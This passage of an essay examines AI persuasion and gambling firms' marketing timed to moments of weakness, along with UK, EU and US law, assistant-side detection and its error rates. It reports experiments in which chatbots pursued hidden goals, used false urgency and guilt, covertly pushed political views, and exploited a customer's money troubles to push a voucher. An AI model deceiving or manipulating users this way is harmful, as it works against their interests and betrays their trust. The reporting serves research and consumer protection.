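|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These are big differences for a single conversation. The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for harmful financial switches with the neutral agent, which would narrow that gap but leave it large. Most people also rated the manipulative agents as helpful. However, people give in more easily over a hypothetical purchase than over their own money. Participants may also have assumed that an assistant supplied by researchers was meant to help them, whereas Dana knows that a bookmaker's chatbot is meant to get her to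 bet.

The tactics made little difference to how many people switched. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a much larger set of experiments at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting people to favour a risky investment fund. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative techniques, including false urgency and appeals to guilt, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that argued for one side.

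In conversations about public policy, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when not. It often changed people's minds about equally in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, perhaps because people noticed them, or because the model used them when it was already failing to persuade.

The results also depended on the subject. The model was most effective in finance, where both versions made people more likely than the card readers to reverse their choice of fund and to stake a small bonus on it. It was least effective in health, where the version without manipulation instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already held. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's health safeguards or unusually persuasive cards may explain this. They also note that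 their measure of success includes people the model convinced with good arguments, so it isn't a count of people manipulated.

The two studies suggest that a seller's chatbot may be a problem for Dana if it is fluent and the seller gives it the wrong goal, even if it uses no psychological tricks.

### Strong in a long conversation, weak in passing

AI can now persuade people better than expert debaters can, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several models with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters shifted opinions on British policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a neutral chat, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more.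 After the debaters practised against the AI that had outperformed them, it still shifted opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

The AI's advantage over human debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Normally it produced 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Its speed and length let it include far more factual claims, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Making more claims faster is a different advantage from knowing when someone is upset.

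AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers did. Each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to AI raised it by 21p.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That might disappoint a political campaign, but a bookmaker needs Dana to stay persuaded only until she makes the deposit.

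People in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation, which typically lasted about a quarter of an hour. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead had 3,160 American voters use a general-purpose assistant for eight weeks. Some people's version quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. At the end, some of those who had used the normal version had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

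Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). The 1-point change could be due to chance, although a more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect.

The covert chatbot's main problem was delivering its message. Even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned. Among people who did see the argument, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth of the open conversation's, probably because a passing remark is a weak argument. Users of the covert version also rated it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

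A betting company has fewer obstacles. Dana opened the app to bet, so its chatbot wouldn't have to wait for the subject to come up or hide its purpose. She would still have to reply, though. At 00:40 she is awake, holding her phone and thinking about the match, which may make her much more likely to start a conversation than she would be at work. Timing could make AI more effective by getting the conversation started, even if her judgement were no worse than usual.

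### Does a weak moment make AI more persuasive?

None of these experiments randomly varied people's state or when the AI approached them. Sabour and colleagues screened out people whose health might make the study distressing, and Akbulut and colleagues left studying the exploitation of vulnerable people to future work. Both had good ethical reasons, but their results mostly describe volunteers who weren't particularly distressed.

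*Persuasion Games using Large Language Models* (2024) varied the buyers' emotions and found that the sales agents did best with neutral buyers. But the buyers were language models too, so the result may show only how a model portrays an angry customer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI was less persuasive to people who were generally inclined to think hard. This finding compares different people, so it doesn't show whether the same person is easier to persuade when tired.

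Health researchers have come closer to testing the effect of timing. *Engagement With a Behavior Change App for Alcohol Reduction* reports that the makers of Drink Less, an app for cutting down on alcohol, moved its daily notification from 11 a.m. to 8 p.m. to help users when they might be more tempted to drink. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* describes the trial they then set up, which repeatedly randomised whether each user got a message at 8 p.m. and recorded whether the user opened the app within an hour. But opening an app is a poor guide to what people do next. In *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, tailored messages got patients with high blood pressure to use an app more but did not make them more active in the short term.

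To measure the harm from timing, a study would have to compare the effect of the same AI message at two kinds of moment:

extra harm from timing = (harm with the message − harm without it, at a weak moment) − (harm with the message − harm without it, at an ordinary moment)

Suppose that out of 1,000 customers at a weak moment, 18 make a deposit they regret if they get the message and 10 do if they don't. At an ordinary moment, the figures are 12 and 4. More people regret their deposits at the weak moment, but the message adds eight regretted deposits either way, so its timing does no extra harm. Researchers who looked only at people who got the message would compare 18 with 12 and wrongly conclude that the timing caused the difference.

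The extra harm from AI timing its persuasion to moments of weakness is therefore an inference from separate findings about impaired judgement, learned targeting and persuasive chatbots. None of these studies measured it, and it could be smaller than they suggest. A tired person might check fewer of the claims in a 294-word reply, but might also stop reading after the first few lines.

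## Does the law already stop sellers from exploiting weak moments?

If Dana complained about the 00:40 message, her bookmaker could answer that she had agreed to get it. British companies generally need people's consent to send them marketing by email or text, and Dana ticked a box when she opened her account. A recovering gambling addict, known in court as RTM, challenged that defence by suing Sky Betting and Gaming.

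### The Sky Betting case

RTM gambled with the company between 2017 and 2019. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), when he activated his account he clicked "accept and close" on a banner about cookies, the small files websites use to track visitors. The company then placed cookies on his devices, processed his data and sent him targeted marketing. He said this fed his addiction and increased his losses.

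UK data protection law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company has to prove that it was. In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice held in the High Court that RTM's consent fell short. According to the official summary of the Court of Appeal's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), she found against the company on all three questions she considered: whether he had really agreed in his own mind, whether he had at least made a fully autonomous choice, and whether the company had enough evidence of consent.

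The judge accepted that RTM had mental capacity and had taken deliberate steps to agree. He wanted the marketing, "even perhaps craved it", according to a passage in *“Consent” must be assessed objectively, says Court of Appeal* (2026), a post on the information law blog Information Rights and Wrongs. But she thought that for someone whose gambling was already out of control, consent forms were only "barriers to gambling to be overcome". The company had adopted the controls that gambling regulation required, but she held that these could only reduce the risk of marketing to someone like RTM, not remove it. She also held that everything the company had done with his data was unlawful.

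On 21 April 2026, the Court of Appeal unanimously overturned her decision. Lord Justice Warby held that consent is something a person does, so courts should judge it by outward behaviour. The company must show that the customer did something that signified agreement, such as ticking a box, and that the agreement met the four legal conditions. A court can ask whether the wording was clear or whether the company bundled marketing in with other terms, but not whether this particular customer was too vulnerable to choose freely.

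Warby relied partly on the wording of the law, which refers to consent that someone has "given" and to an "indication" of their wishes. He also thought the High Court's test was unworkable, because any customer might later turn out to have had a hidden addiction, so a company could never be sure it had complied. The same problem would affect other businesses, such as those selling alcohol. Courts also generally hold people with mental capacity to their decisions, even unwise or irrational ones.

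The point about certainty is a good objection to punishing a company for something it couldn't have found out, but a weaker one to a compromise that the company and the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, both suggested. Under that compromise, a customer's vulnerability would matter if the company knew or should have known about it. The court rejected this too, as inconsistent with the legislation. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the court did accept that a company's general circumstances count, so a business with many vulnerable customers may need to use simpler language with all of them.

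### A possible route through fairness

Two remarks in Warby's judgment may help future claimants, although they weren't part of the decision and so don't bind other courts. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, he suggested that agreement might not be "unambiguous" if the customer had told the company about an affliction that cast real doubt on their ability to choose freely. Fischer says she emailed her DraftKings host about perhaps quitting gambling completely, and an email like that might count as telling the company.

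Warby's other remark was about the rule that companies must process personal data fairly even when they have consent. He said someone might argue that processing was unfair if it happened "at a time when the data controller knew or should have known" that a disability or outside factor had compromised a person's ability to choose. He added that Gambling Commission codes on protecting vulnerable people might be relevant in future cases.

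Fairness is a much better basis for Dana's complaint than consent. She consented once, on an ordinary afternoon when she was calm, so her consent would probably have been valid even under Collins Rice's test. But the company has to treat her fairly every time it uses her data, including at 00:40. She would still have to show that it knew, or should have known, that her judgement was impaired. It knew she had just lost £200, but many people lose that much without their judgement being impaired.

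The Court of Appeal sent the case back to the High Court, which has yet to decide RTM's separate claims about unfair processing. He has also appealed, but for now the objective test remains the law. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that the court gave him permission "in part" on 28 September 2026. He had asked it to consider whether consent has a subjective element, along with two procedural questions, and the public case summary doesn't specify which of these the court will hear.

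Some coverage has missed the successful appeal. Direct Message News' *Judge rules sky bets marketing unlawful* (2026), dated 31 August, reports the High Court's ruling over 1,389 marketing emails as though it still stood. It discusses what might follow "if the reasoning holds through appeal", although the appeal had succeeded four months earlier.

### Suing for negligence

A customer could instead sue for negligence, but would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care and caused their loss by breaching it. Such claims have mostly failed in Britain. CMS, another law firm, describes how a Mr Gibson sued Betfair and lost in the Court of Appeal because Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known that he was a problem gambler. The case left in place a 2008 ruling, *Calvert v William Hill*, that gambling companies owe customers no general duty of care.

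Graham Calvert had a better case than most, because he had asked William Hill to exclude him from telephone betting and it had failed to do so. He still lost his claim, because the courts thought he would have ruined himself with another bookmaker anyway. Dana's claim could fail for the same reason, since the message didn't cause her loss if she would have bet that night without the free bet.

The High Court considered a much more serious case in November 2026. Luke Ashton, who had a gambling disorder, had died by suicide, and his widow argued that Betfair had failed to identify and respond to his gambling. The court dismissed her claim and, according to *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (Tupikova, 2026), refused to turn the regulator's code into a duty of care. Bethan Lloyd, a gambling lawyer quoted in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims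 against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026), thinks the judgment matters mainly because it narrows when a court will treat a company as having known about a customer's disorder.

If a bookmaker is liable only for what it knows, it has an incentive not to build software that detects problem gambling, because the software could increase its legal risk. A duty based on what a company should have known reduces that incentive, but only if courts expect companies to look at the data they already use for marketing.

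American courts have also been reluctant to find that gambling companies owe vulnerable customers a duty of care. In 2010, the Indiana Supreme Court rejected a claim by a woman who had lost $125,000 in one night at a casino. She said the casino knew she was a pathological gambler and had lured her there with free transport, food and a room. The court held that the state's gambling legislation, which included a self-exclusion scheme, ruled out the duty she claimed. In 2024, a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed Sam Antar's claim that BetMGM had kept him gambling with bonuses despite signs of addiction. On the judge's view, an online sportsbook owes at-risk players no duty of care beyond what its regulators require.

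In newer American lawsuits, plaintiffs avoid the question of what a betting company knew about a particular customer by treating its app as a defective product. A manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design without knowing anything about the person it injures. A court could ask whether an app that sends bonuses right after losses is unreasonably dangerous, and whether the company could have used a safer design, such as one with a pause.

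But claims about timing face an extra difficulty in the United States. In 2023, the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let several design claims against social media companies proceed, but held that the First Amendment barred one about the timing of the platforms' own notifications, because deciding when to publish is part of free speech. Advertising gets weaker constitutional protection, so this reasoning might not apply to a bookmaker. Plaintiffs suing betting companies must also prove that the design caused the losses, but the best trial of direct marketing tested the effect of receiving messages rather than the effect of their timing.

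### Vulnerability in European law

European law comes closer to describing what may have happened to Dana. The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two of the bans in Article 5 concern manipulation and vulnerability. An older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, covers selling with or without AI.

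| Rule | Whose weakness counts | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulative techniques | Anyone's | The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, which appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision and led to a different choice; significant harm is at least reasonably likely |
| AI Act, exploiting vulnerabilities | People who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | The system's aim or effect was to materially distort behaviour; significant harm is at least reasonably likely |
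| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, undue influence | Anyone in a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement | The trader knew about it and used it to influence the decision |

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities mostly covers lasting conditions. A gambling disorder might qualify as a disability if it were long-term. But having lost £200 an hour ago does not count as a vulnerability due to age or disability, or due to economic situation if the person can afford the loss.

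The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans accept that temporary unemployment or heavy debt can be a specific economic situation, but they exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it. A lender whose AI picked out people who had just lost their jobs could therefore be breaking the law, while one whose AI picked out people who had just been through a break-up would probably escape this ban. This distinction is odd, since an upset person may judge a loan offer just as badly as an unemployed one.

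The ban on manipulative techniques applies whatever the kind of weakness, so it is the more promising one for exhaustion or distress. But it is hard to show that a technique was manipulative when the message was an ordinary free bet offer. Under the guidelines, a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, which would help in cases where software had learned, without being told, that people deposit more after losing. However, the preamble to the AI Act also protects common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with other laws, which may include free bets, since bookmakers have offered them for years.

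Both bans require significant harm, and one regretted £25 deposit does not qualify. But harm can build up over time, so an authority could look at what a year of such messages did to a customer. It would also need to show that the software was AI. Simple code that sends a bonus after every heavy loss would probably fall outside both the Act and New York's proposed rule.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists timing among the factors that can make a sales practice aggressive, and its wording about a "specific misfortune" fits a passing state. It would fit Calo's example of a florist who takes advantage of a customer's quarrel. However, the trader has to be aware of the misfortune, and the misfortune has to be grave. A human host who knew that a customer was behind on her rent would meet the awareness condition. It is much less clear that a company meets it when its software has only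 found that a pattern in the data predicts deposits.

Dana lives in Britain, where the AI Act doesn't generally protect her. British consumer law grew out of the same directive and is in some ways more helpful. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, timing is also relevant, and people can count as vulnerable because of their circumstances as well as their age or health. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. This law could cover a free bet timed to a loss, but somebody would have to test that.

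The European Commission has concluded that existing consumer law doesn't deal well enough with manipulative design or with personalised marketing that exploits vulnerabilities. It plans to fill the gaps with a Digital Fairness Act, and scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. Parliament and the member states then have to agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year, so the Act is not yet in force.

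### Rules about when sellers can make contact

Detailed marketing rules avoid most of these arguments about what someone was thinking. Since May 2025, British gambling companies have had to let customers choose which products they want to hear about and through which channels. If Dana agreed only to emails about sports betting, her bookmaker can't text her about its casino. Companies also have to stop marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm, but each company decides what counts as a strong sign.

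Good evidence supports the opt-in rule. In Rockloff's trial, bettors who turned off direct marketing spent less and reported less harm. But the rule applies when a customer signs up, so if Dana agreed then, it doesn't limit messages sent after midnight or after a loss. Guidance under the British advertising code discourages gambling adverts that create undue urgency, especially during live events. A free bet that expires in 30 minutes may well go against that guidance.

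Some laws also restrict the hours when sellers can advertise, but many of these push gambling adverts into the night. In 2020, Spain confined most gambling adverts on television and radio to between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. Germany bans adverts for online slot machines and casino games on broadcast media and the internet between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m. These rules aim to protect children, who are mostly asleep during the permitted hours. But the adults still watching at 3 a.m. may include many tired people and many problem gamblers. The SAFE Bet Act in the United States has the same drawback because it also leaves a night-time window for adverts.

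In the United States, federal regulations forbid telemarketers from calling people at home before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. without their permission, but the rule doesn't cover app notifications. A similar curfew for betting notifications would be easy to enforce, though the National Consumers League's test suggests that it would block very few.

Customers in Britain and the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so someone who buys a coat at midnight doesn't have to prove that she was tired. The right doesn't cover gambling, because gamblers would cancel their losing bets. A rule that protects gamblers therefore has to take effect before they bet.

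### The Lords' proposed advertising ban

*Gambling Harm—Time for Action* (2026), published on 17 September by the British House of Lords Liaison Committee, recommends a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising "as soon as practicable", with a transition period and some exemptions. The report gives an estimate of 1.0 to 1.5 million problem gamblers in Great Britain and argues that the industry relies heavily on a small group of high-spending customers. The committee expects a ban to reduce gambling in general, and problem gambling with it.

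If the government wouldn't accept a full ban, the committee wanted it at least to restrict the most harmful kinds of advertising. In its inquiry, the committee looked at inducements that convey urgency, whether "free bet" is an appropriate term, and whether to ban direct marketing completely or allow it only to members of VIP schemes. The VIP option would spare most customers but still allow messages to the people who lose the most money, so it would not have protected Fischer.

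The industry disputed the Lords committee's data, objected to a ban on gambling ads while other reforms were under way, and warned that it would help illegal operators (Bjoerck, 2026, *Industry challenges the evidence behind the Lords' call*). In November, the government rejected the ban, arguing that it wouldn't target those most at risk and could make it harder for customers to tell licensed companies from illegal ones (Bjoerck, 2026, *UK rejects Lords’ call for gambling ad ban*).

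The worry about illegal operators is partly justified, because advertising is one way people learn which companies are legitimate. It applies much less to direct marketing, which goes to people who already have an account. The complaint that a ban isn't targeted also supports a narrower rule, such as no promotions for 24 hours after a heavy loss. Ministers may not currently be able to impose even this rule on online adverts, because the Gambling Act 2005 limits their powers in that area. The government has agreed to look for a way to close this gap, but it first needs a suitable bill.

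A rule about heavy losses would also meet Warby's objection to the High Court's test. A bookmaker can't be certain that a customer isn't an addict, but it can easily check whether she lost £200 tonight. But nobody has shown how much harm the timing adds, so the government would be relying on evidence that direct marketing does harm in general and on a guess that messages after a loss are among the worst.

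### Regulating sellers or equipping users

If a rule like this would work, Dana might not need an assistant at all. A rule protects everyone with an account, including people who have never used an assistant or wouldn't think to ask one about gambling. It also puts the cost on the company that profits from the message. If governments come to expect people to protect themselves with software, they may feel less pressure to regulate, which would leave people without good software worse off than before.

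Suppose that of every 100 harmful offers, licensed companies send 90 and illegal ones send 10. A rule that stopped 60% of the licensed companies' harmful offers would prevent 54 if every licensed company obeyed it. An assistant that blocked 80% of the harmful offers its users received, from licensed and illegal companies alike, would prevent eight if one customer in ten used it. About two-thirds of customers would have to use the assistant for it to prevent as many as the rule.

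The comparison depends heavily on whether companies obey the rule. Swansea University's *Nine in 10 UK gambling websites breaching data privacy law, study finds* (2026) reports that 86% of UK-licensed gambling websites were breaking data protection law. If companies obeyed the new rule equally rarely, and the compliant ones sent 14% of the licensed offers, the rule would prevent only about eight in 100, roughly as many as the assistant. Compliance would probably be higher, because the Gambling Commission can take away a company's licence, whereas the Information Commissioner only reprimanded Sky Betting's owner for placing cookies unlawfully.

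Enforcement can also be very slow. The marketing in RTM's case dates from 2017 to 2019, and the courts still haven't finally decided whether it was lawful. An assistant could have started deleting the emails the day he asked it to. It could also delete messages from offshore companies, which have little reason to obey the Gambling Commission. Blocking these messages matters most for the heaviest gamblers, some of whom look for illegal sites after excluding themselves from the licensed ones.

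Another drawback of broad bans is that they treat everyone alike. A customer who bets £5 on Saturdays and likes getting a free bet would lose it under the Lords' proposal. An assistant could leave his messages alone and delete Dana's, if each had said what they wanted. A ban on all direct marketing therefore needs more justification than a filter that people choose for themselves.

Even so, the case for regulating sellers seems stronger wherever a regulator can write a simple rule and check that sellers follow it. Assistants are more useful for offers that a rule can't easily cover, and for messages from sellers who ignore the rules. Using both would help Dana most. With the numbers above, the rule would leave 46 of every 100 harmful offers, and an assistant would let about nine of those reach its user.

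Regulators can also obtain evidence that no assistant has. The Gambling Commission could demand the bookmaker's records and find out whether a £200 loss triggered the 00:40 message or whether the message went to every customer who had bet on football that day. Dana's assistant would have to guess from the message and whatever else is on her phone.

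## Can an assistant tell when a user is being targeted at a weak moment?

At 00:40 Dana's assistant has to work out whether she is in a moment of weakness and whether the bookmaker's system timed its message to reach her in one. Either can be true without the other. She may be exhausted and miserable when a routine promotion goes out to every football bettor, or she may be thinking clearly when the software messages her because she has just lost.

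Clues to a user's state come mostly from her phone. The time is the easiest clue to get, but it is weak evidence of vulnerability because customers keep most of what they order after midnight. Bank alerts show how much she is spending and how fast, and a watch can estimate how long she has been awake. Typing may also help. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* describes a month-long study of young adults with a history of hazardous drinking, in which heavy drinking was associated with the time, the day of the week, how long the screen was on and how often people pressed keys.

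An assistant can look for clues to targeting in the message and in what happened before it. A countdown or an unrequested bonus shows that the sender wants a quick decision, as many advertisers do. It is more suspicious if offers keep arriving after a gambler loses, withdraws money or tries to stop.

A loss is a less reliable sign of Dana's state than one might expect. In *Between-session chasing of losses and wins in an online eCasino*, Zhang, Rights and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.9 million sessions from 15,544 customers of a Canadian online casino. On slot machines, a loss one standard deviation above a gambler's own average was associated with a 9% longer gap before the next session, and a similarly large win with a 7% shorter one. Only roulette players returned sooner after bigger losses, which the researchers had expected of gamblers generally. Some gamblers may have stayed away because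 they had run out of money, and the study didn't measure people who keep betting without a break, as Dana might. Individuals also differed widely, so an assistant would do better to learn what Dana does after a loss than to assume she is like everyone else.

### One message or forty nights

Suppose there are two kinds of bookmaker. One ignores results and sends Dana a late offer on 40% of the nights she bets. The other sends one on 60% of her losing nights and 20% of her winning nights. An offer on a losing night is therefore 1.5 times as likely to come from the second kind (60% against 40%), if both kinds were equally likely to begin with. An assistant that started with those even odds should, after seeing one such offer, think there is a 60% chance that the bookmaker is reacting to her losses, which is too low to justify an accusation.

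Suppose the assistant has tracked the bookmaker's offers for ten weeks, covering 20 losing nights and 20 winning ones. Offers came on 12 of the losing nights and four of the winning ones. That record is about 32 times as likely if the bookmaker reacts to losses as if it doesn't, so the probability that it reacts to losses rises from 50% to about 97%.

The main evidence of targeting is the comparison with winning nights. An assistant that counted only the 12 offers that followed losses might conclude that the bookmaker was timing them to those losses, even if just as many had followed wins.

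The pattern could still have an innocent explanation. Dana may bet more on the nights she loses, and the bookmaker may send offers to anyone who is betting a lot. The assistant could reduce this problem by grouping the nights by whether her first bet won. If she usually starts with a similar bet, that result is largely luck, and it comes before she could start chasing losses. Even then, a clear pattern would show only that offers follow losses, not that Dana judges the offers badly.

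### How well software can read a state

Health researchers have worked for years on recognizing when someone is at a weak moment. One tool they use is the just-in-time adaptive intervention, an app that uses changing information about a person to decide when to offer help. In *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions*, Dowling, Rodda and Merkouris (2023) explain how they built two for gamblers. The framework distinguishes vulnerability, when someone is susceptible to a bad outcome, from receptivity, when they are able and willing to take in help and use it.

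One of the apps, GamblingLess: In-The-Moment, asks users three times a day how strongly they crave gambling, how confident they are of resisting and how well they expect gambling to turn out. If the answers suggest trouble and the user is available, it offers a short psychological exercise. Dowling and colleagues cite studies in which cravings and changes in confidence predicted gambling soon afterwards, but passing changes in expectations did not.

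An assistant can be right that a user is vulnerable and still choose a bad time to speak. Dana at 00:40 may be vulnerable but not at all receptive, because she wants her £200 back, not a breathing exercise. *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* similarly suggests that its fixed cut-offs for distress may have picked out moments when people were upset but saw no opportunity to seek support.

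Researchers usually score these detectors by their AUROC, which is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a random moment when a person was stressed than to a random moment when they weren't. Guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

Models that infer mood from sensor data do poorly on people whose data they weren't trained on. Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*, gave Apple Watches to people with depression and asked them five times a day how they felt, over three eight-day periods. They trained their models on 195 people and tested them on another 50. The models could barely detect sadness or stress, although the score for sadness rose to 0.71 when the test compared only "not at all" with "extremely". Akre-Bhide and colleagues cite a study in which giving the model some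 of a person's own data raised its accuracy at predicting mood from 59.4% to 78.7%.

Asking people how they are doing works much better than checking their call and text logs. *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance* (Wyant, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) followed 151 people who had recently given up drinking. Four times a day, for up to three months, they answered questions about things like cravings, stress and any alcohol they had drunk. A model used their answers to predict whether they would drink in the next 24 hours. In the same project, *Evaluating cellular communication sensing for lapse risk prediction during early recovery* (Wyant, Yu and Curtin, 2026) tested the participants' call and text logs. The logs predicted little, and adding them to answers from a questionnaire given at the start of the study didn't improve predictions.

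Betting records fall somewhere in between. Heirene, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, surveyed 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites about gambling problems and linked their answers to their account records. The most useful account data for predicting problem gambling included age, how often people deposited on the days they bet, and their average stake. Adding survey answers about how many betting accounts a person held and how satisfied they were with their gambling improved the predictions a lot.

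| What the software used | What it tried to detect | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Phone and watch sensors | Stress at that moment | 0.55 |
| Phone and watch sensors | Sadness at that moment | 0.57 |
| Call and text logs | Drinking in the next day | 0.59 |
| Questions four times a day | Drinking in the next day | 0.91 |
| Betting records | Problem gambling | 0.75 |
| Betting records and two survey answers | Problem gambling | 0.85 |

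The 0.91 is impressive, but it comes from people who were trying not to drink and were paid to answer questions. The model did worse on people's first lapse, at about 0.78, and that case is closer to an assistant's situation with a new user. Its AUROC was also 0.04 lower for women than for men, and 0.13 lower for participants who were Hispanic or not white, though there were only 20 of them.

The last two rows describe a lasting vulnerability. They could help an assistant decide whether to worry about Dana in general, but a model that detects a gambling problem doesn't show whether she is more vulnerable at 00:40 than at noon. Even the lasting condition is hard to identify. Heirene and colleagues' research summary reports that only 33% to 50% of the customers the models flagged as high-risk were high-risk, and recommends using the results to guide proportionate support rather than to label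 people. The published error rates imply that between 16% and 20% of the sample was high-risk. If only 3% of customers were high-risk, about one in eleven of a similar model's flags would be correct.

Most research on betting accounts can't be checked against gamblers' own reports. In *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, Delfabbro, Parke and Catania (2023) reviewed 58 publications and found that only six included an independent self-report measure. Many of the others used stand-ins for harm, such as whether someone had closed their account.

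A watch that detected craving would be more useful to Dana than a model of her betting habits, but there is little evidence that a watch can do this. *Using Passive Sensing to Isolate a Biosignature for Craving* (Mei, Emery and Eddie, 2026) compared heartbeat patterns with reported alcohol cravings in 40 people and found two statistically significant links. But the two heartbeat measures normally rise and fall together, and here one went with more craving and the other with less. With 400 observations, that could easily be a quirk of the analysis. For gambling, *Identifying Predictors of Gambling Episodes and Craving Using Ecological Momentary Assessment* describes a plan to combine Apple Watch data with repeated questions, but it has no results yet.

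### Reading the message

An assistant can also look for manipulation in the wording. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested this on companies' chatbots. In one example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. After the airline told it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the smaller sum.

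Jiang and colleagues collected 619,600 replies from 15 models and built detectors for those that used a customer's situation as leverage. Trained detectors were right 79% of the time, on a test where guessing would score 50%. Language models prompted without special training averaged 62% at best. The task isn't easy for people either, since the two human annotators disagreed about some replies.

The trained detectors did worse on vulnerabilities that weren't in their training data. This matters for Dana because the study covered distress, lack of money, lack of knowledge and having nobody to ask, but not tiredness or a recent loss. Detecting whether the company had ordered the push was also hard. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal, the detectors' AUROC was 53%, close to guessing. Training on a wider range of instructions raised it to 84%.

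Models can also look for deceptive design on websites, such as a cancel button that leads through five more screens. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026), an AI agent found 91% of the cases in which a site had added unnecessary steps, but only about 40% of those in which it had hidden information. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), a second model checked for deceptive designs while an AI agent used the web. The second model caught at least one deceptive design in 63% or more of the tasks that contained any, but its accuracy on individual steps ranged from 32% to 71%, depending on the model.

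Newer models probably do better on all of these tests, but they still can't detect targeting from a message that shows no sign of it. Dana's free bet offer doesn't mention her loss, and the same words sent at noon would be an ordinary promotion. Even a model that read messages perfectly would need the log of her losing and winning nights. Tracking over time also helps with chatbots, and Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that tallies manipulative tactics across a whole conversation in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*.

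### Acting on an uncertain alarm

Suppose that 5% of the moments when Dana gets a message are moments of weakness. Her assistant catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 messages, 50 arrive at weak moments and the assistant flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. So:

share of alarms that are right = 40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

Seven in ten of the detector's alarms are false, even though it is a good detector. If the scores for weak and ordinary moments follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.93, the same as Wyant and colleagues achieved earlier when predicting drinking in the next hour. A detector as poor as the one for sadness, if it also wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary messages, would catch only about 15% of weak moments. About 7% of its alarms would be right, compared with 5% if it flagged messages at random.

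Catching more of the weak moments wouldn't help much. If the assistant caught all 50, about 34% of its alarms would be right. Halving the false alarms instead would raise the figure to 46%. Raising the alarm only in suspicious circumstances, such as when a betting offer arrives soon after a loss, would help even more. If 20% of those offers reach Dana at a weak moment, about two-thirds of the original detector's alarms about them would be right.

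Whether 30% is good enough depends on what the assistant does next. Let p be the probability that Dana is in a moment of weakness, B the benefit of stepping in when she is, and C the cost of stepping in when she isn't. Stepping in is worthwhile on average if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose the assistant could delay the offer by ten minutes or block all betting until morning. The block would help more if Dana were about to chase her losses, but it would be far more annoying if she weren't. Putting rough money values on both:

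| Action | B | C | Smallest p that justifies it | Average gain when p is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute delay | £10 | £1 | 9% | £2.30 |
| Block until morning | £20 | £30 | 60% | −£15.00 |

An alarm that is probably false can therefore justify a delay, but the block would need much stronger evidence. At 60%, the block is better than doing nothing but still worse than the delay. It is better than the delay only if p is above 74%, because its extra £10 of benefit has to outweigh its extra £29 of cost.

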